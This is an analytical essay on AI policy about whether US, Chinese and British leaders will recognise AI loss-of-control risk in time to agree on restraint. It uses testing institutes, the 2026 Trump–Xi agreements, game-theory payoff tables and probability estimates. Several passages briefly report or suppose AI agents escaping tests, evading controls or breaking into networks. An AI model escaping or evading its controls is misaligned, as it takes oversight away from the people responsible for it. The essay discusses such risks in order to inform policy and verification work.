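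The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the testing centre had also stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

Findings withheld from the public can still reach the president, so he may know more than outsiders can tell, but they cannot check what he has been told. In 1986 the *New York Times* could print NASA's documents on the booster seals within two weeks of the Challenger accident because someone leaked them. Citizens, legislators and foreign governments now have to guess what CAISI has found, and if an adviser softens a result before it reaches the president, there is no public copy that others could use to correct it.

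### Britain's institute

Britain has had a body of experts on advanced AI inside government since 2023, set up under a prime minister, Rishi Sunak, who was already paying attention to warnings about the technology. In April that year the investor Ian Hogarth published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for AI companies to slow their race to build "God-like AI". On 24 May Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the statement after the meeting mentioned existential threats. In June Sunak put Hogarth in charge of a new taskforce that reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute.

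Hogarth went from warning in a newspaper to advising the prime minister in about two months. The institute did not yet exist, so it played no part. The warning succeeded because of personal access, a prime minister interested in technology, and an entrepreneur he trusted. Einstein's letter reached Roosevelt in much the same way.

The institute outlasted Sunak, who lost the election of July 2024. Labour governments under Keir Starmer and then Andy Burnham kept it. In February 2025, shortly after Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris summit's declaration, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work to security and crime. But its staff kept testing models and publishing the results, including those of the tests in August 2026 that went wrong under their supervision.

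On 30 November 2026 Burnham gave the plainest warning about AI of any sitting leader of a major country. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) records him urging all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, because it might soon reach a tipping point and begin improving itself without human direction. He said he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

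This appears to be recognition in the strict sense, though it has required little sacrifice from Burnham so far. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), he wants international principles before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had called for a law in September. No British-owned company is at the frontier of AI development, so when a British prime minister asks for restraint, he is mainly asking Americans and Chinese to show it.

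### Whether a standing body shortens the path

On paper, British and American testers are about equally far from their national leaders. A finding goes from the tester to the head of the institute or centre, then to a minister or secretary, then to the leader. With the invented four-in-five chance of being passed on at each of these three steps, it would reach the leader about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51) in either country.

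| | Britain's AI Security Institute | America's CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to | The technology secretary | The commerce secretary, and increasingly the White House |
| Publishes its findings | Yes, though it withholds some details | Has stopped |
| Access to unreleased models | By agreement with developers | By agreement, but the government has shown that it can force a withdrawal |
| Leader's public view | Humans could lose control | Safety fears are a hoax |

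The administration has been shortening the American path. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan in October to move three of the centre's senior officials into the White House, to report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, and a White House official attributed the move to coordination problems. Removing one step would raise the invented odds of a warning reaching the top from 51% to 64%.

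Tullock would have favoured the shorter chain. However, it places the testers under advisers who have a policy to defend, and Kratsios has spent two years arguing for light regulation. He may pass on bad results faithfully, but the centre no longer publishes anything that would reveal it if he didn't. When an institute is slightly further from the leader's office, some information is lost on the way, but the institute can contradict the people in between.

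The British evidence suggests that a standing body helps more with the later stages of a warning than with the speed of the first report. Its staff can follow up a warning for years and repeat a company's tests. They also have no product to sell, so a leader who distrusts Amodei can consult them instead. On 1 December, the day after Burnham's speech, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network unaided in every completed run, though without safeguards or active defenders. The result supported OpenAI's own rating of the danger. Burnham may have known the result before he spoke, but nothing public shows that it shaped the speech.

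Britain's institute depends on American companies to let it test their models before release, and since June 2026 the US government has shown that it can decide who gets to use those models. If Britain lost that access, the institute would have to wait for a model's release, and the prime minister would learn of a new danger at about the same time as everyone else.

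## From seeing the risk to agreeing on restraint

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and AI came up each time. So far they have agreed to hold talks and to tell each other about serious AI incidents. Trump's treasury secretary says they also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. Neither leader has promised to limit the AI that his country's companies build.

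### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The Beijing summit produced a promise of new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). An earlier dialogue, under President Biden, met in Geneva in May 2024 and then lapsed. Trump said that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", including on biological, nuclear and cyber risks (quoted in America First Policy Institute, *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support*). The former American officials in Chow's article, however, wanted the talks because Washington would learn about China's advances and weak points.

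On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York to prepare the second summit. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes their proposal that each government notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Trump didn't seem eager for more. On the day of the summit he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi used the meeting to urge safeguards (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026), but neither leader accepted the American companies' calls for a slower pace (ChinaTechNews, *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi*, 2026).

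The summit seemed to have ended without a formal AI agreement, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) said on 25 September. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The White House said the two sides had also agreed to call the technology Super Intelligence, Trump's name for it. China's State Council confirmed the dialogue and the channel the next day, but called the technology AI throughout the passages quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments were describing the same agreement differently within a day, although the name itself hardly matters.

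The fact sheet promised another exchange by November, which IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) interpreted as the next Trump–Xi meeting. Bessent expected more from it, saying in a speech on 10 November that the two countries would share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced AI chips.

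Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, and that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Earlier that day he had told other Asia-Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed to be managed carefully.

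He also told them that the United States would not allow rules that would "control and stifle" AI. Reports differ on one word he used. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) says he opposed "robust" regulation, while the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) says "globalist". An American president who opposes robust regulation has ruled out almost any serious limit, whereas one who opposes globalist regulation has ruled out a world regulator but could still make a deal with Beijing. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) interprets his remark in the second sense.

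The news about military AI came from Bessent, in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) records him giving a broad version of the agreement, in which humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and a narrower one, in which no major military operation starts without a human. A drone that picks its own target would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. The account from China's official news agency, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), mentions neither version, nor any guardrails. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither side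 had explained how the military understanding would work.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the agreements oblige anyone to do

| Step | What the two sides undertook | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Talks on AI safety (May) | To meet | The agenda |
| AI dialogue (September) | To exchange views on risks and benefits, next in November | Who takes part, and what follows from it |
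| Incident channel (September) | To set up a line between the governments | Which incidents count, how soon to report them, what to say |
| "Minimum guardrails" (November) | Nothing specific | What the guardrails are |
| Humans in military decisions (November) | By Bessent's account, to start no major operation without a human | The wording, the meaning of "major", and any way of checking |

None of these steps limits what a company may train, use internally or release. Only the military understanding counts as restraint, and it is easy to accept because generals do not want a machine to start a war without their approval. China had also accepted something similar in November 2024, when Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

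The incident channel could be the most useful of the five. If an AI agent broke out of an American company's test and into a Chinese power network, it would look to Beijing like an American attack, and a quick, credible explanation could stop a retaliation. But a leader can want such a channel without believing that anyone will ever permanently lose control of AI, so wanting one is weak evidence that the leader recognises that risk. Bessent presented the dialogue partly as a way to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

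Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it isn't clear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what notice each side would owe the other. Governments settled such questions for nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl explosion, when they adopted a convention on notifying one another. It covers accidents whose radioactive release could cross a border, and lists what the affected state must report, starting with the accident's time, place and nature.

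A government also can't pass on what it doesn't know. Anthropic took about seven months to notice its incident of January 2026, and until then no government could have reported it over a hotline. A hotline therefore depends on the domestic reporting rules in both countries, which are narrow in California and mostly cover data and content in China.

A line is also useful only if somebody answers it. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly and colleagues argue in their title that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts valued the September summit for the same reason. The summit produced no breakthrough, but it set up working groups that might keep a dispute from growing.

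### What changes when a leader believes the warning

Suppose two leaders must each decide whether to restrain their country's AI developers or let them race, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are what each outcome is worth to the leader who is choosing.

| | The other leader restrains | The other leader races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 5 for a leader who doubts the danger, 3 for one who believes in it | 2 |

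The two kinds of leader differ only in how they value racing while the rival holds back. A doubter sees a lead over the rival as the best result. A believer thinks a country that wins the race may be unable to control what it has built, and so would rather nobody raced.

Let *p* be the leader's own estimate of the chance that the other side restrains. Restraint yields 4 if the other side also restrains and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 4*p*. For the doubter, racing has an expected value of 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Restraint would be better only if 4*p* were more than 2 + 3*p*, which would require *p* to be more than 2. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the doubter races whatever the rival is likely to do.

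For the believer, racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, and restraint is worth 4*p*. Restraint is therefore better when *p* is more than two-thirds.

If both leaders doubt the danger, both race and get 2, though each would prefer the 4 that comes from joint restraint. Theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If only one is convinced, the doubter still races and the believer, expecting this, races too, so persuading one leader does not change the outcome. If both are convinced, joint restraint and joint racing are both stable, but restraint, the better outcome, requires each to be fairly sure of the other. Theorists call this game a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can bring down a stag only if nobody runs off after a hare.

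Two-thirds is a demanding level of trust. Suppose a leader accepts everything the scientists have said but has no idea what the rival will do, and so puts the chance of its restraint at one-half. That leader still races, because racing yields 2.5 on average and restraint yields 2.

The threshold depends on the payoffs, which are invented, and it falls as a leader becomes more frightened. It drops to one-half if the leader thinks racing alone is no better than both sides racing (2 instead of 3), or still values racing alone at 3 but values a race between both sides at only 1. So a warning that convinces a leader more deeply reduces how much that leader needs to trust the other side.

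The game also assumes that each government decides only once. Real governments could restrain a little, watch, and continue if the rival does the same. In repeated play even two doubters can cooperate, because a leader who breaks the arrangement gains 1 immediately (5 instead of 4) and then loses 2 in every later round (2 instead of 4). The prospect of those losses is enough to deter cheating if the chance of another round is always more than one-third. That works only for leaders who think there will be another round. Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" describes a contest that ends when somebody gets far enough ahead, and on that view a rival's later retaliation doesn't matter.

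### Being able to check

Suppose inspectors have a chance of catching a country that races in secret, early enough for the rival to resume racing. Both then get 2, as if they had raced from the beginning. If the chance is one-half, a doubter who cheats gets 5 half the time and 2 the other half, which averages 3.5. A leader who holds back while the rival cheats averages 1 instead of 0.

| Chance of catching a cheat in time | A believer restrains if *p* is above | A doubter restrains if *p* is above |
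|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | Never |
| 50% | 40% | 67% |
| 80% | 18% | 22% |

With good enough inspection, it hardly matters whether a leader believes the warning. Scientists who can't persuade a leader of the danger might therefore do more good by working on ways to verify compliance with an agreement. The nuclear record fits this fairly well, since the 1963 test ban covered only the tests that each side could detect from a distance.

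Checking AI development is harder than detecting a nuclear test, but may be possible. Training the largest models takes many thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few factories and sit in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training, so that inspectors could later compare these with the developer's account of the training run.

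Other parts of AI development would be much harder to see. From outside, a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, so a limit on chips would become less restrictive over time. Inspectors would also need access to secrets that companies fear could help their rivals. Anthropic redacted METR's report partly for that reason, and it would trust a team from Beijing far less than it trusts METR.

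Export controls may make counting chips harder. Bessent said in his interview that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy with a licence, because it was trying to build its own. Washington has some idea of how many Nvidia chips exist and where they went, but it would have to ask Beijing about the Chinese ones.

### Knowing that the other leader knows

Even without inspectors, *p* rises when one leader has reason to think the other believes the warning. Suppose Trump and Xi are both privately convinced of the danger, but Xi puts the chance that Trump is convinced at 60%. Xi knows that a doubter always races, so he can't put the chance of American restraint above 60%. That is below two-thirds, so he races. Trump may reason the same way about Xi, and then both would race although neither wanted to.

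Xi might be 90% sure that Trump is convinced of the risk and still expect him to race, if he thinks Trump doubts that Xi is convinced too. A secret briefing that persuades one president therefore does little for restraint, because the other doesn't learn of it. A public event that both attend does more, because each sees the other hear the warning.

Public statements made for other purposes can make agreement on restraint harder. Trump aimed his September dismissal of the safety fears mainly at American companies and voters, and Beijing was replying to Amodei when it spoke of "fear-mongering", but officials in both capitals read the other side's words for signs of what it will do. The Shenzhen meeting had a similar problem, because Trump and Xi issued no joint text on military AI that each could have quoted to the other. An American secretary described the understanding on television, and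 the Chinese account left it out. Intelligence services on both sides may know more than the public does about what the other leader believes, which would help if their chiefs trust what they collect.

### Assessments that several governments share

The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN scientific panel, which involve governments to different degrees, can also show each leader that rivals have received the same warning.

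Independent experts write the *International AI Safety Report* and decide what it says, while a panel of advisers nominated by about 30 governments and international bodies comments on drafts. No government has to accept any of the report, which keeps the text frank but also lets leaders ignore it without contradicting themselves. The United States backed the first edition, published in January 2025, but declined to back the second, TIME reported in February 2026. This was close to the worst combination for building trust between Washington and Beijing, because China's government remained associated with the report after America's had stepped away.

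The UN General Assembly created its panel in August 2025. The 40 members serve as individuals, and the United States voted against their appointment the following February. The panel's remit excludes military uses of AI, the one area in which Bessent says the two leaders agreed on a limit.

The best-known alternative is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1990. Scientists write its long reports, and government delegates then go through the short summary line by line, with the scientists in the room, until no government objects to any sentence. This makes it hard for a government to claim afterwards that its own delegates thought the science was wrong.

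The drawback of the IPCC's approval process is that every government can edit the summary. In April 2007, according to press reports at the time, China and Saudi Arabia were among the governments that objected to a statement of "very high confidence" that warming was already affecting many natural systems. The approved sentence kept the finding but dropped the phrase. In 2014 the economist Robert Stavins, who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that delegates had removed almost three-quarters of the draft summary text on his subject because each passage made some government uncomfortable. The full chapter stayed as the scientists had written it.

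Delegates add text as well as cutting it. Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts with approved summaries in a 2016 study and found that government review generally made the text longer. Some additions were clarifications that delegates needed to use the findings at home.

Approving a scientific report doesn't bind a government for long. In October 2018 the IPCC's members approved a report on what 1.5°C of warming would do. At the UN climate conference that December, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" it.

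More than three decades of shared climate assessments have not stopped emissions from rising worldwide. One reason is that a country that keeps burning coal gets the whole benefit and bears only a small part of the harm, so even a leader who accepts the science faces something like a prisoner's dilemma. Believing a warning about loss of control could have more effect, because a system that nobody can control would endanger the country that built it at least as much as its rivals. This danger to the builder reduces the payoff for racing alone from 5 to 3 in the game. The same reasoning applies much less to misuse, which a leader may expect to harm mostly other people.

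Climate science also changes slowly enough for delegates to negotiate over it. The IPCC publishes a full assessment every six or seven years. But events overtook the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* within months, so a summary of AI risks would probably be out of date before delegates approved it.

Joint testing might work better than an agreed text. If American and Chinese testers ran the same experiment on the same model and both watched it evade its controls, neither government would have to take the other's word for it. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected in Shenzhen could lead to such tests, since laboratories that use the same method can compare results. Testers could start with Chinese models that anyone can download, because no company would have to reveal a secret.

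### The odds of being in time

We can only guess how likely both leaders are to recognise the risk while restraint is still possible, but a simple formula makes the guesses explicit. Suppose that a leader who has not yet recognised the risk has the same chance of doing so each month, that the average wait is *d* years, and that *T* years remain before restraint would come too late. The chance that the leader is still unconvinced after *T* years is e^(−*T*/*d*), where e is about 2.718, so the chance of recognising the risk in time is 1 − e^(−*T*/*d*).

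With an average delay of two years and three years left, this gives a 78% chance that one leader recognises the risk in time. If two leaders come to recognise it independently, the chance that both are in time is 0.78 × 0.78, or about 60%. With one year left, the chances are 39% for one leader and 15% for both. Needing two leaders therefore reduces the chance by less than a quarter when three years are left, but by more than half when one year is left.

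The two need not learn independently, since a visible accident could convince both at once. If there is a 30% chance of such an accident within three years, the chance that both are convinced in time rises from 60% to 72% (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60). At the same yearly risk, the chance of an accident within one year is 11%, which raises the chance that both are convinced within that year from 15% to 25%. The possibility of an accident makes a larger relative difference when time is short, because the slower route through advisers and reports is then unlikely to convince both in time.

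Finally, two convinced leaders still have to agree, and both the game and the history suggest that they may not. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev both wanted deep cuts and discussed abolishing nuclear weapons altogether. They left without a deal because they could not agree on what testing of Reagan's "Star Wars" programme to allow outside the laboratory. Fourteen months later they signed a treaty that removed a whole class of missiles. The table uses one-half as the chance of agreement.

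| Average delay | Time left | One leader in time | Both, independently | Both, allowing for an accident | Both in time, and they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 years | 95% | 90% | 93% | 47% |
| 2 years | 3 years | 78% | 60% | 72% | 36% |
| 5 years | 3 years | 45% | 20% | 44% | 22% |
| 1 year | 1 year | 63% | 40% | 47% | 23% |
| 2 years | 1 year | 39% | 15% | 25% | 12% |
| 5 years | 1 year | 18% | 3% | 14% | 7% |

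The last column runs from 7% to 47%, and none of the inputs that produce this range is unreasonable.

### How little fixes the inputs

The average delay is the input with the most historical evidence, but the delays vary widely. Trump took eleven weeks from the American government's first report of the outbreak to treat Covid-19 as an epidemic at home. Nearly five years passed between the Bravo test and the pause in nuclear testing, and more than nine before the treaty. The warning about loss of control took about five years to reach a speech by Xi. These cases also make success look more likely than it is, because they leave out warnings that never persuaded a leader and so have no delay to measure.

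Delays arise at different stages in China and the United States, so using one average for both is a simplification. Xi already repeats the general warning but may hear late about a particular Chinese model, while Trump heard the warning within days and publicly rejected it. If one leader's average delay is two years and the other's is five, the chance that both are in time over three years is 35%, much closer to the slower leader's own chance than to the faster leader's.

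The formula also assumes that a convinced leader stays convinced. Trump's term ends in January 2029, within the three-year window. If leaders stay convinced for four years on average, then with a two-year delay and three years left, the chance that both are convinced when the time runs out falls from 60% to 36%.

Nobody knows how much time is left to agree on restraint, and experts disagree. Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction covers a decade, while Burnham thinks that AI could soon begin to improve itself. Most published forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, and far fewer are about when governments will agree to limit it. Older forecasts of restraint are a reason to doubt confident predictions in either direction. In March 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Fewer than ten had them at the end of the 1970s, partly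 because governments negotiated a treaty against their spread.

Negotiation uses up some of the time left before the danger arrives, however long that is. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the test ban less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, but they had already been discussing it for years. If an AI agreement took a year to negotiate and the danger were three years away, the leaders would have only two years to recognise the danger, and the chance that both did so independently would fall from 60% to 40%.

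Accidents also convince leaders less reliably than the table assumes. The OpenAI agents' escape in July 2026 was public, and both governments knew about it. Two months later they agreed on an incident channel but not on any limit. China's state security minister concluded from the power of American models that his country needed better defences, and an accident could easily push a leader to race harder for the same reason. If only half of the visible accidents convinced both leaders and the other half changed nothing, the 72% would fall to 66%. If some accidents made a rival more suspicious, it could fall below the 60% that the leaders would reach without any accident.

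A chance of about one in four that both leaders recognise the danger and agree on a limit within three years seems defensible, and perhaps one in ten within one year. Someone who thinks two frightened leaders would almost certainly agree could double both figures, and someone who thinks neither country would ever admit the other's inspectors could cut them to nearly zero. Verification is the easiest of these factors to improve, because engineers can work on ways of checking an agreement now, before either leader is convinced.
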